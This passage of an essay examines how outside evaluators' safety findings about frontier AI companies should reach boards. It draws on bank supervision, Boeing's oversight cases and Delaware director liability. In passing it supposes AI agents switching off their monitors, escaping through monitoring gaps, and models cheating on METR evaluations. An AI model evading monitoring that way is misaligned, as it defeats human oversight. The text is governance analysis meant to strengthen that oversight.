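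Some evidence suggests that directors with relevant expertise help. In *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (2005), Agrawal and Chadha compared US companies that had corrected their published earnings with similar companies that had not. Corrections were less common where the board or audit committee had an independent director with financial expertise. The independence of the board or committee as a whole made no detectable difference. This seems to conflict with the later study, in which more independent boards reduced fraud, though the two studies measured different things at different times.

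Agrawal and Chadha found a correlation, so the experts may not have prevented the errors. A company with careful managers and clean accounts may find it easier to recruit a respected accountant. The directors who told Cohen and colleagues that such expertise had helped also have an interest in believing it.

An AI company's board could similarly require at least one independent committee member to have designed, run or reviewed evaluations of AI models. Such a person would have seen the figure of 11.3 hours and quickly asked how METR had scored the cheating. They could also tell when management's reply to a finding didn't address it.

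However, one expert can't cover everything. Accounting is a fairly unified subject, while external evaluators test for biological weapons knowledge, hacking, deception and weak monitoring. A specialist in model robustness could judge whether a safeguard resists attack, but might know no more about growing a pathogen than a lawyer on the same committee. A company should therefore disclose which subjects its expert knows, so the committee can see where it needs help.

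The other directors may also stop thinking about technical matters. If the other four members of a committee always vote with the expert, the company needs to persuade only that person. The expert may have ties to the company. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Christiano, for example, once worked for the company he now helps to oversee.

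That history hasn't made him obviously deferential. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He also said his forecast of when AI might fully automate AI research was extremely uncertain. The rest of a committee should want to hear both confident judgments and admissions of uncertainty from its expert, and should worry if it hears only confident judgments.

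### Training every director

Training all the directors would make them less dependent on one colleague. Article 20 of NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires such training for members of the management bodies of important organisations, such as energy companies and hospitals. They must learn enough to identify risks and judge how the organisation manages them. The article also makes these bodies responsible for approving and overseeing measures against cyber risks. The directive sets no minimum number of hours and no exam, so a single afternoon of training might satisfy it.

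A board could do better by working through a real evaluation. In half a day with the GPT-5.6 Sol report and someone who runs such tests, most directors could learn to ask what the range around an estimate is, who supplied the evidence, and what happened to the awkward results. These questions would be useful for almost any finding and would make it harder for either side to win an argument with jargon.

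Detailed knowledge goes out of date much faster. In November, five months after the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR published a new set of results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A director who had learned what the June figures meant would have had to relearn part of it before the end of the year.

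Training can also make people overconfident. A director with half a day's instruction may feel able to overrule an engineer on a point that takes years to understand. If management chooses the trainer, the directors may learn the company's view of which risks matter. The committee should choose the trainer itself, preferably someone who has criticized the company before.

### An adviser of the board's own

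A committee that lacks the right knowledge can hire it. Audit committees already have the power to engage advisers at the company's expense under section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley, and an AI company could give its safety committee the same power by resolution. The committee could then bring in a biologist for one finding and a security specialist for another, instead of hoping that a single director understands both. (Relying on an expert can also affect directors' legal position.)

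A second opinion can help even if the adviser is no more reliable than management. Suppose each judges correctly 80% of the time whether a finding is serious, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree 32% of the time, and directors will know to look more closely at those findings. When they agree, they will be right about 94% of the time. If the adviser repeats management's view, the two will always agree but be right only 80% of the time.

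The adviser's independence therefore matters as much as their skill, and it is hard to secure because a specialist who advises the committee this year may want a contract or a job from the company next year. The committee should hire the adviser itself and ask about the adviser's other work for the company, as it should with the evaluator.

An adviser also adds another step at which findings can be lost or distorted. In the earlier example, the evaluator's own copy reached the directors intact 90% of the time. If an adviser then summarises it and preserves its meaning 80% of the time, directors who read only the summary will get the finding intact 72% of the time. The adviser may side with the evaluator as easily as with management, or leave out a point because it seems obvious. Directors should keep the evaluator's text and treat the adviser's work as notes on it. They should also hear from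 the adviser in person, not through an executive.

Advisers can also weaken management's sense of responsibility, as Pate warned about Peach Bottom. The committee can limit this by calling in advisers only when the evaluator and management disagree about a serious finding.

### A report written for directors

The cheapest improvement is for evaluators to write something that directors can use. A one-page report could sit on top of the full technical one. For the hypothetical company with the monitoring gap, it might look like this:

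| Part of the report | Contents |
|---|---|
| Finding | The monitoring system does not cover about 10% of the AI agents' activity. The directors have understood that it covers everything. |
| Confidence | High that the gap exists: the evaluator ran 50 harmless test actions inside it, and the system flagged none. Moderate on its size: the evaluator measured one week of activity and estimates between 8% and 13%. |
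| Not tested | Whether any agent has already misused the gap. The evaluator asked for six months of logs and received two weeks. |
| Management's answer | The agents in the gap have no network connection, so the risk is low. Management will extend monitoring within 30 days. (The evaluator checked 40 of these agents and found that nine did have a connection.) |
| Decision required | Whether to stop the connected agents until monitoring covers them, which management says would delay two projects by two weeks, or to accept the risk for 30 days. |

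A director with no technical training could use this page to ask why the evaluator received two weeks of logs instead of six months, and why management believed that none of the agents had a connection. They could also ask management to confirm the number of nine agents by the next morning, so they would not have to take either side's word for it. In this case, reporting directly to the board helps even though nobody on the board could build a monitoring system.

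The page works partly because the finding is simple. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluator would have to explain under "confidence" that it distrusted its own measurement but still held a view about the model, and some readers would remember only one of those points. An evaluator who wants to be useful may give a firmer answer than the evidence supports, because "we don't know" seems like too little to show for a month's work. Many researchers do the opposite and qualify everything until the reader can't tell what worries them.

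Writing for directors also gives the evaluator some power over the decision. The model report lists two choices, but the company could also cut the nine agents' network connections. A director might not think of this option, though an engineer would immediately. Management should therefore be able to add options to the last part of the page, but not remove any. The evaluator should also attend the meeting to correct misunderstandings, which can arise even when the page is well written.

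## Would directors be given more than they can use?

A director who can understand one finding may still be unable to deal with three hundred. Directors work part-time, and the time they spend on a minor logging fault leaves less for deciding whether to release a model. If serious findings are mixed in with trivial ones, directors may miss the serious ones, and management can later say truthfully that the board had the report. US bank supervisors have worked on this problem for years, because they send written findings to the boards of the banks they examine.

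### What bank supervisors send to boards

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sends examiners into banks to check that they are sound and obey the law. When examiners find a weakness that the bank must correct, they issue a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the weakness could put the bank at significant risk, is a significant breach of the law, could seriously harm consumers, or has become more important because the bank neglected an earlier criticism. Either finding normally stays open until examiners confirm that the bank has dealt with it.

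The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings* (2013, SR 13-13) sets out how examiners report to bank boards. Examiners generally address their findings to the board, or to a board committee that meets regularly and keeps minutes. They use set wording to state what the board or the bank "is required to" do, and by when. The board must reply in writing with its plans, and examiners later check the work. For large banks, examiners also write an annual report that can group the open findings by theme, so that directors can see which are most urgent. In guidance attached to the letter, the Federal Reserve accepted that directors might not fix the problems themselves, but it wanted them to know about significant ones and to be accountable for the bank's safety.

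The Federal Reserve was already trying to protect directors' attention. The letter abolished a milder category, called observations, so that boards could concentrate on deficiencies. Examiners could still suggest improvements to management, but anything they expected the bank to act on had to be a formal finding. This may have backfired, because an examiner who wanted a bank to tidy up its paperwork now had to drop the point or put it in front of the board.

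### The case for sending most findings to management

Four years later, the Federal Reserve proposed that examiners instead send most findings, even most of the urgent ones, to senior management (*Proposed Guidance on Supervisory Expectation for Boards of Directors*, 2017). Examiners would send a finding to the board first only if the board's own governance was at fault, for example because directors were not holding executives to account. They would also go to the board if management had failed to fix a serious problem. Otherwise, the board would set a policy on when management had to escalate findings, and management would keep directors informed about its progress in fixing the problems.

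SR 13-13 had often led directors to believe that they should get directly involved in fixing problems. The Federal Reserve also thought that boards were spending significant time on work outside their main job of guiding strategy, deciding how much risk to take, holding executives to account and protecting the independence of risk managers and internal auditors. Directors of large banks had trouble preparing for meetings and could be "overwhelmed by the quantity and complexity of information they receive".

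The evidence came from a multiyear review of how boards work and from discussions with independent directors. The Federal Reserve also found 27 letters in its own guidance, some on subjects as narrow as farm lending and the settlement of foreign exchange contracts, that together contained more than 170 expectations of boards. That is a lot to ask of part-time directors, but most of these expectations were standing duties, which the Federal Reserve could remove without changing who received its findings. The notice doesn't report how many hours directors spent on findings, or whether boards that received fewer findings did their main job better. Directors also have a reason to tell a regulator that it expects too much of them.

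The Federal Reserve wrote that boards are at an inherent disadvantage because they depend on senior management for the quality and availability of information. Its proposal to send findings to management would increase that dependence.

The proposal was also mainly about who should correct a problem. Under the joint route, the board would learn about a problem without taking charge of correcting it, but the directors would still have to do the reading.

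In February 2021, the Federal Reserve completed part of its reform by issuing new guidance on what makes a large bank's board effective. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) observed that boards received substantially more information after the financial crisis. Under the guidance, effective directors tell management what information they need and also look for it elsewhere, including in discussions with the Federal Reserve's senior supervisors. In a separate letter, the Federal Reserve (2021) announced that it had revised twelve of the 27 older letters, made nine inactive and kept six unchanged.

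The Federal Reserve did not adopt the plan to send most findings to management. Mayer Brown's *US FRB Finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance* (2021) lists that change among the items still outstanding, and SR 13-13 stayed in force. The Federal Reserve did drop the 2017 proposal's invitation for boards to submit assessments of their own effectiveness, which it had estimated would take each bank 1,000 hours the first time.

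### Fewer findings instead

Regulators have since tried to reduce the number of formal findings. In October 2025, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) directed Federal Reserve examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to focus too much on procedures and documentation. Each finding had to be specific enough for "a person of ordinary intelligence" to know what was wrong and what would count as fixing it.

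Aiken and Williams also announced that the Federal Reserve would amend SR 13-13 to bring back observations, which it had abolished in 2013 so that boards could focus on what mattered. Restoring them would let examiners mention small shortcomings without making formal findings of them, so that examiners could also focus on what mattered. The Federal Reserve released an updated statement of its principles in April 2026 (Bonici and Gannon, 2026, *Revised Fed Principles Balance Risk And Remediation*).

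Sweet (2025) reports that banking trade groups praised the 2025 principles and that Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's previous head of supervision, criticised them. One danger is that a procedural fault can be the first visible sign of a more serious problem. At an AI company, a missing log might be a clerical error or the only trace of an agent that had learned to switch off its monitor.

Two other regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), finalised a rule in August 2026. According to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* (2026), the FDIC will replace its term for findings, "matters requiring board attention", with the one the other regulators use, which omits the word "board". Banks must still present formal findings to their boards. The larger change is that a formal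 finding must now involve either a breach of banking law or an imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. Anything weaker can be an observation, which the bank need not show its board. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026) notes that the rule takes effect on 2 November and that formal findings may become less common.

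The OCC and FDIC kept the board as a recipient and concentrated on deciding what was serious enough to send it. Their approach is a better model for AI companies than the 2017 proposal.

### Thirty-one findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. This might suggest that its board had more warnings than it could handle.

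The bank had put much of its money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that on 8 March the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on selling securities and tried to raise capital. The bank's deposits were 94% uninsured, and customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more, and regulators closed it on 10 March.

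Thirty-one findings aren't too many to read. If each took a director 15 minutes, reading them all would take less than eight hours. Discussing each one in committee for half an hour would bring the total to about 23 hours, or three working days, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a bank in trouble.

Directors can still miss the main danger in a list that long. The bank failed because three weaknesses combined: losses on its securities that exceeded its capital, depositors who were likely to run, and poor preparation for borrowing from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends to banks that need cash quickly. If the directors saw these as separate items, they could have approved a repair plan for each without realising that the weaknesses together could destroy the bank.

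The directors may also have had too little of the right information, because some warnings they needed were never written. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommends that supervisors assess both forward-looking risks and relevant financial indicators.

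Officials put more weight on inaction. In the letter introducing its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure a textbook case of mismanagement. It said senior leaders had failed to manage basic risks, directors had failed to hold them accountable, and supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. SR 13-13 applied throughout, so the board should have received the supervisors' findings and answered them in writing. Evidently that was not enough to make management fix the bank's problems, though it is hard to tell whether directors ignored the warnings or believed management's assurances about them.

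In September 2026, Bowman announced the first results of an independent review by the consultancy Starling (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). The review found that Federal Reserve supervisors knew or should have known about Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the bank collapsed, but did not act decisively. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and that it was unclear who had the authority to decide.

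The review is politically contentious. Senator Elizabeth Warren said it appeared to "rewrite history". She had earlier objected to Starling's connections with Randal Quarles, the former head of supervision who led the effort to narrow boards' duties. The Federal Reserve did not publish the full report with Bowman's speech, and Campbell (2026) notes in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the preliminary version assesses the conclusions of three earlier government reviews. Still, Barr's review and Starling's agree that supervisors did too little about the vulnerabilities they identified.

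The Silicon Valley Bank case therefore suggests that directors need someone to tell them which findings threaten the company's survival, and that supervisors can be slow to do so. It is only weak evidence that directors are given more findings than they can use. The Federal Reserve now has examiners report unresolved concerns to senior officials every month, so in effect its leaders hear directly from the people who find the problems. The review has also informed a restructuring of the Fed's supervision, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

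### Forty findings out of 360

Suppose evaluators produce 360 findings a year about one AI company, 12 of them serious. The company's safety committee has time to read 40 findings properly.

If the evaluator sends everything and the directors pick 40 at random, they will read one finding in nine. On average they will see 1.3 of the 12 serious ones, and about one year in four they will see none. Real directors would do better, because some titles sound worse than others, but they would probably still miss most of the serious findings.

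Now suppose management picks the 40. It knows the systems and can easily recognise the serious findings, but four of the 12 would embarrass a senior executive. It passes on only one of those four and seven of the other eight, so the directors read eight serious findings, six times as many as they would find at random. Management would have to hide 11 of the 12 before directors were better off reading 40 at random. An evaluator who insists on sending the board everything could therefore leave it worse informed than a fairly self-interested management would.

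However, as in the earlier filtering arithmetic, embarrassing findings are the least likely to reach the directors, who are missing three of the four. Management is also least likely to deal with these findings unprompted.

The evaluator could instead sort the findings, using severity thresholds agreed in advance with the company. Suppose it recognises 11 of the 12 serious findings and misses one because it doesn't know the system well enough. It also wrongly grades 5% of the 348 minor findings as serious. The directors then receive 28 findings, 11 of them serious, and have time to read them all.

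This result depends on the evaluator not raising too many false alarms. If it wrongly upgrades 20% of the minor findings, the directors receive 81 findings, can read only about half of them, and see about five serious ones. With these numbers, the evaluator sorts findings no better than management does once it wrongly upgrades about 13% of the minor ones.

| Who sorts the findings | Findings sent to directors | Serious findings they read, out of 12 |
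|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 360 | About 1 |
| Management | 40 | 8, including 1 of the 4 embarrassing ones |
| The evaluator, with few false alarms | 28 | 11 |
| The evaluator, with many false alarms | 81 | About 5 |

A company could also combine the last two methods of sorting. In the better case, the directors have time for 12 findings beyond the evaluator's 28. Management could be allowed to add a couple that it thinks the evaluator has underrated, but not to remove any. It might well add the one the evaluator missed.

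For now, 360 findings a year is unrealistically high for one company, since the Belfer Center's count works out at about 320 published findings a year for the whole industry. A safety committee could probably read everything that outside evaluators currently write about its company. That may change if assessments become continuous and evaluators use AI agents to look for faults. Charnock and colleagues note that the Hugging Face investigators had to hand over substantial analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Such agents could produce hundreds of findings in a week, many of them wrong. An evaluator who forwarded them unchecked would create a situation close to the one in the last row of the table.

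The assumption that only 12 findings are serious may be too optimistic. In the Belfer count, 16% of findings met the criteria for significant risk. At that rate, 360 findings would include about 58 serious ones, and directors with time for 40 couldn't read them all even if the sorting were perfect. They would need more time, a higher threshold, or a company with fewer serious faults.

### What a severity threshold has to specify

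A severity threshold is a rule for deciding which findings go to the board. It has to specify which harms count and how likely they must be. The OCC and FDIC use two levels of likelihood. They will call a practice "unsafe or unsound" if it has already done material harm or is likely to, while a formal finding requires only that harm could reasonably be expected under current or foreseeable conditions. They declined to put numbers on "likely" or "material", and instead require examiners to support their judgement with objective facts and sound reasoning.

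Bank examiners can use words like these because they have legal authority and a long record of earlier cases. An evaluator arguing with a chief executive about what "material" means has neither, so it needs a more concrete rule. For the hypothetical company with the monitoring gap, the contract might require the evaluator to tell the board whenever an agent with a network connection can act unmonitored for more than an hour. The evaluator would have to demonstrate the gap in a test or show that the company had refused to provide the evidence needed to check. Without the second option, the company could prevent a report to the board by withholding logs.

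Under this rule, the evaluator would tell the board that a tenth of activity is unmonitored, because it found nine agents with a network connection in that gap. If none had been connected, the finding would have fallen below the threshold. The directors should still hear about it, since they believe the monitoring covers everything. The contract could therefore also require the evaluator to report to the board any finding that contradicts something management has told the directors, however small the risk.

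The threshold should also specify how confident the evaluator has to be. Federal Reserve staff hesitated when they weren't certain, and an evaluator with a reputation to protect might do the same. If the standard is "more likely than not", an evaluator who is 70% sure has to report the finding and can include that figure. The contract should name the person who decides whether a finding meets the standard, so that nobody waits for a colleague to decide.

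A minor fault can become serious if nobody fixes it. The Federal Reserve treats some repeated criticisms as urgent for this reason, and an AI company could send its board any finding still unresolved after 60 days. Several minor findings can also add up to a serious one. Ten minor faults in the same monitoring system may mean that nobody is maintaining it, so the evaluator should grade the faults as a group as well as individually.

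The right threshold also depends on what the company is doing. The OCC and FDIC may apply a lower threshold as a bank's risks increase. The same gap in monitoring matters more when the agents are good at hacking, so an AI company should lower its threshold when it starts using a more capable model.

The board committee should approve the threshold before the assessment begins, after hearing from both management and the evaluator. If management set the threshold alone, it could decide in advance what the directors would not hear. The evaluator might set it very low to avoid being accused of withholding findings. The 2017 proposal had the board set the escalation policy but let management apply it, so management would still have judged the seriousness of its own problems.

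If either side later asks to change the threshold, the committee could apply the new threshold to last year's findings and see which of them it would no longer have received. Directors without technical training can easily judge a list of five such findings, even if they struggle to judge a definition of "material".

### How people can get round a threshold

People can aim just below any precise threshold. If the board hears only about gaps that cover more than 5% of agent activity, management can describe a 12% gap as three separate gaps of 4%, each belonging to a different team. Grading related findings together makes this harder. Management can also move the unmonitored agents into a category that the threshold doesn't cover, such as "test systems", even though the agents still do the same work.

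The evaluator may grade dishonestly too. It may call a serious finding moderate so that it is invited back, or call everything serious to avoid blame if something goes wrong, which leaves the directors to work out which findings matter most. The committee can discourage both by asking for a count of findings at each grade and a written reason for any grade that changes between the draft and the final report.

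Companies can also exploit the rules for closing a finding. Aiken and Williams told examiners not to keep a finding open to see whether a completed repair would last. Examiners were to close it, watch for the problem to return and hold the bank accountable if it did. They were also to rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm the repair, unless the auditors had a poor rating. This can work for a supervisor who will return, but an AI evaluator may not return for months, if at all. A company could extend its monitoring for the final test and cut it back a week later. A finding serious enough for the board should stay open until the evaluator, or an internal auditor who reports to the board, has repeated the test without warning.

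The committee can check the grading by reading a few of the findings it wouldn't normally see. In the better version of the illustration, 332 findings stay below the threshold, and the directors still have time to read ten of them. If a tenth of the 332 deserved a higher grade, a random sample of ten would include at least one of those about 65% of the time. The sample would catch a single misgraded finding only 3% of the time, but it makes habitual undergrading risky. The committee has to draw the sample itself from the evaluator's full list, because management would be tempted to pick ten harmless findings.

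## Does knowing more expose directors to liability?

An evaluator's report can become evidence against the directors who receive it. If a company ignores a warning and something goes wrong, shareholders may sue the directors, who can no longer say they didn't know. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a board to leave the findings with management and ask for a summary. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may similarly fear hosting evaluators at all, since outsiders could uncover improprieties that create legal risk.

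Delaware law matters most here because OpenAI and Anthropic, like many large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware. Under that law, directors can be held liable for arranging never to hear about a danger, as well as for hearing about it and doing nothing.

### The duty of oversight

In a Caremark claim, shareholders accuse directors of failing to oversee their company. The name comes from a health-care company whose shareholders sued its directors over illegal payments to doctors. In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, said that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings such problems to their attention. The judge, William Allen, also called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on (quoted in *Duty of Oversight*, 2026).

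In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court described two ways directors can breach the duty, and *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) repeats them. They can fail completely to set up a system of reporting and controls, or they can have a system and consciously fail to monitor it, which includes ignoring its warnings. Both require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job, so even gross negligence is not enough.

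*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first kind of claim more realistic. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company's managers dealt with food inspectors and discussed operations with the board, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim go ahead because directors must make their own effort to monitor a risk that is central to the business. Dangerous capabilities and failing safeguards are probably central risks for a company whose product is a frontier AI model.

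Shareholders usually bring these claims in a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The board normally decides whether a company sues anyone, so the shareholders must first show that too many directors face a substantial likelihood of liability for the board to decide impartially. Most of the important rulings come at this stage, before anyone has testified.

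Direct reporting lowers the first exposure, because a committee that hears from an outside evaluator every quarter can hardly be accused of having no source of information. But the reports may also contain warnings the directors would not otherwise have seen, and they could breach the duty by ignoring them.

### The Boeing board that heard too little

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge of the Court of Chancery, let the main claims against them go ahead. She decided only whether the allegations, if true, supported a claim.

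*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2021) held that the shareholders had adequately alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board didn't discuss it regularly. No procedure required management to bring safety problems to the directors. Management reported when it chose to, and mostly passed on good news or commercial information. People inside the company had seen signs of trouble with the aircraft, but that information never reached the board.

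This is an example of filtering, and the directors' ignorance didn't protect them. Zurn could infer bad faith because the board of an aircraft manufacturer had made so little effort to learn whether its aircraft were safe.

She also accepted the second kind of claim. The first crash was a warning about the aircraft, but the directors did not hold a call about it for more than three weeks, and attendance was optional. They largely accepted the chief executive's assurances and treated the crash as a publicity and legal problem. The lead director later gave reporters a much more flattering account of what the board had done, which Zurn took as a sign that the directors had known what they should have been doing.

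The ruling meant that a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, according to JD Supra. The parties settled that November for $237.5 million, payable to Boeing. *Duty of Oversight* describes this as one of the largest derivative settlements ever. Boeing also agreed to create an independent board committee on aerospace safety, have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate the jobs of chief executive and chair.

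An evaluator reporting to the board would have made it much harder to argue that the directors had no source of safety information, though it would not have replaced these reforms.

### The Boeing board that heard a great deal

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off another 737 at 15,000 feet. The aircraft landed safely with eight people slightly injured. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and nobody had put them back. Shareholders sued again, this time over how much the directors had heard.

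Boeing's safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and the full board had discussed safety at every meeting. The shareholders obtained the papers and filled 95 pages of their complaint with reports the directors had received about inexperienced workers, defective parts, poor records and other problems. They argued that nearly every report was a red flag, the courts' term for a warning so clear that directors must act on it.

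Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. She objected that the shareholders' theory risked turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Most of the reports described ordinary operating risks, explained what management was doing about a problem, or had nothing to do with the missing bolts. In 2023, management had told the directors that its efforts to stop workers wrongly certifying manufacturing steps had not yet produced meaningful improvement, but Zurn still saw this as a problem management was working on rather than one the board had ignored. The shareholders had also accused the board of setting a reckless production schedule, but Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that the board had agreed to slow production to protect quality and safety.

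In their commentary on the case, *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Boeing's own lawyers (Nelles, Traps and colleagues) stress that detailed records of an engaged board can defeat an oversight claim. They have an interest in presenting their client as a model, but the two rulings do support them. The same judge was much harder on the board with no system than on the board with many warnings.

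However, part of the 2026 ruling supports the case against direct reporting. The workers had also failed to record the removal of the bolts. Two annual reports to Boeing's audit committee mentioned that the aviation regulator had opened investigations and taken formal action against the company. Zurn found the shareholders had not shown that the directors knew what the investigations and formal action were about, so the reports didn't count as warnings about missing records. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, also lists insufficient detail among the reasons many of the alleged red flags failed.

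Boeing's directors were legally safer because the reports were vague. A good evaluator would have told them which records were missing and what could happen as a result. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), shareholders must show that a red flag clearly signalled illegality or impending damage to the company, that the directors consciously ignored it, and that it was closely related to the harm. If an evaluator describes a gap in monitoring and an agent later escapes through that same gap, the evaluator will have supplied most of the connection to the harm that Boeing's shareholders lacked.

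### Why directors might prefer not to have it in writing

Shareholders build these cases largely from the company's own records. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them inspect certain books and records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that in the second Boeing case, Zurn ruled that the shareholders had to draft their complaint using those records alone.

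In March 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed the records that shareholders can get from a company. They can now get mainly formal documents, such as the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials directors received in connection with actions they took. Other documents, including emails, are available only in limited circumstances. Shareholders therefore probably won't see a finding that stays in the head of monitoring's inbox, but the same finding in a committee's papers may be one of the first things they read. The amendment has made the case against direct reporting stronger than it was when the first group of Boeing directors settled.

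To avoid a written record, directors might have the evaluator describe a finding in a private session and let the minutes say only that the committee received a safety update. They would still know about the problem, and the evaluator could testify that they knew. They would also lose their proof of what they had asked and ordered. Boeing's directors won in 2026 with that kind of proof. After the first case, Weil Gotshal (2021) had advised boards to document their safety oversight in a form they could produce under section 220. If a company has no proper minutes, the court can order it to produce other records instead.

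An oral briefing also brings back some of the filtering that direct reporting is supposed to remove. Directors may leave with different ideas of how large the gap is and have no text to check them against. A serious technical finding should therefore be in writing, even if the evaluator also discusses it in a private session.

The company's lawyers could also hire the evaluator, so that the report becomes part of their legal advice. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. A company that tests a model to decide whether to release it is mainly making a business decision. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report in expectation of lawsuits, but the court reasoned that the bank would have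 needed a similar one anyway. Delaware courts can also let shareholders who show good cause see some privileged documents.

Privilege also has practical drawbacks. A company that shares a privileged report with the government or the public may lose the protection, so its lawyers will want few people to see it. That fits poorly with the detailed quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues propose. The lawyers would also stand between the evaluator and the directors, and they could soften findings as management might, for example by changing "the monitor does not work" to "opportunities exist to enhance coverage".

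The company can have the evaluator write an ordinary report about the facts and have its lawyers write a separate, privileged memo about their legal consequences. Directors can then ask frankly whether they might be sued without making the finding itself secret.

### What protects directors who know

The most important protection for directors is that shareholders must prove bad faith. SolarWinds, a software company, lost a large part of its market value after hackers hid malicious code in a product used by thousands of customers. A board committee had received a briefing on cybersecurity, but shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed it in the roughly two years before the attack. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the Court of Chancery dismissed their claim because, although the reporting was poor, they had not shown that the directors acted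 in bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023.

*Bingle* also shows that directors' liability depends heavily on the type of risk. The shareholders hadn't identified any law the company broke by having weak security. According to the passage Zurn quotes, no Delaware case had imposed liability solely for failing to monitor a business risk. Directors have wide discretion over how much business risk to accept, but they can't let the company knowingly break the law.

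Most findings about AI models have so far described dangers that no particular statute forbade, but this is changing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes new state laws that require transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company's framework states that it monitors all its agents, an evaluator's report that it monitors only nine-tenths of them is evidence of a possible legal breach. Directors who had read the report would find it harder to rely on *Bingle*.

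Courts sometimes allow oversight claims to proceed. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes a recent ruling that directors and senior officers may have breached their duties by failing to respond to clear warnings of sexual misconduct. Such claims are hard to prove, as Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) notes, but a specific warning makes them easier to prove.

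Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or from outsiders whom they reasonably believe to be experts and whom the company selected with reasonable care. An external evaluator would usually qualify. If it wrongly tells the board that a safeguard works and the safeguard then fails, the directors should be protected. Direct reporting can therefore also give directors a defence they would otherwise lack.

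The protection is less certain when the evaluator and management disagree. Directors may rely on their officers, but only in good faith. If management says a gap is harmless and the evaluator's tests suggest otherwise, a director can't simply accept the more reassuring account without checking further.

Under section 102(b)(7), a company's charter can free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not from liability for bad faith or disloyalty. As Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* notes, oversight claims can therefore reach directors who have this protection. The protection is most useful to a director who misunderstood the evaluator's report after reading it too quickly, and doesn't help one who understood the report and decided to ignore it.

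Companies also buy insurance for their directors and officers, which typically pays for lawyers and settlements but excludes deliberate wrongdoing established by a final court ruling. Since most cases settle or end in dismissal, directors rarely pay anything themselves. This insurance may become more expensive. The D&O Diary's *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit* (2026) explains that AI disputes are leading to claims against directors under these policies, even where the policies wouldn't normally cover the original dispute. It adds that insurers did not consciously intend to cover some of these risks.

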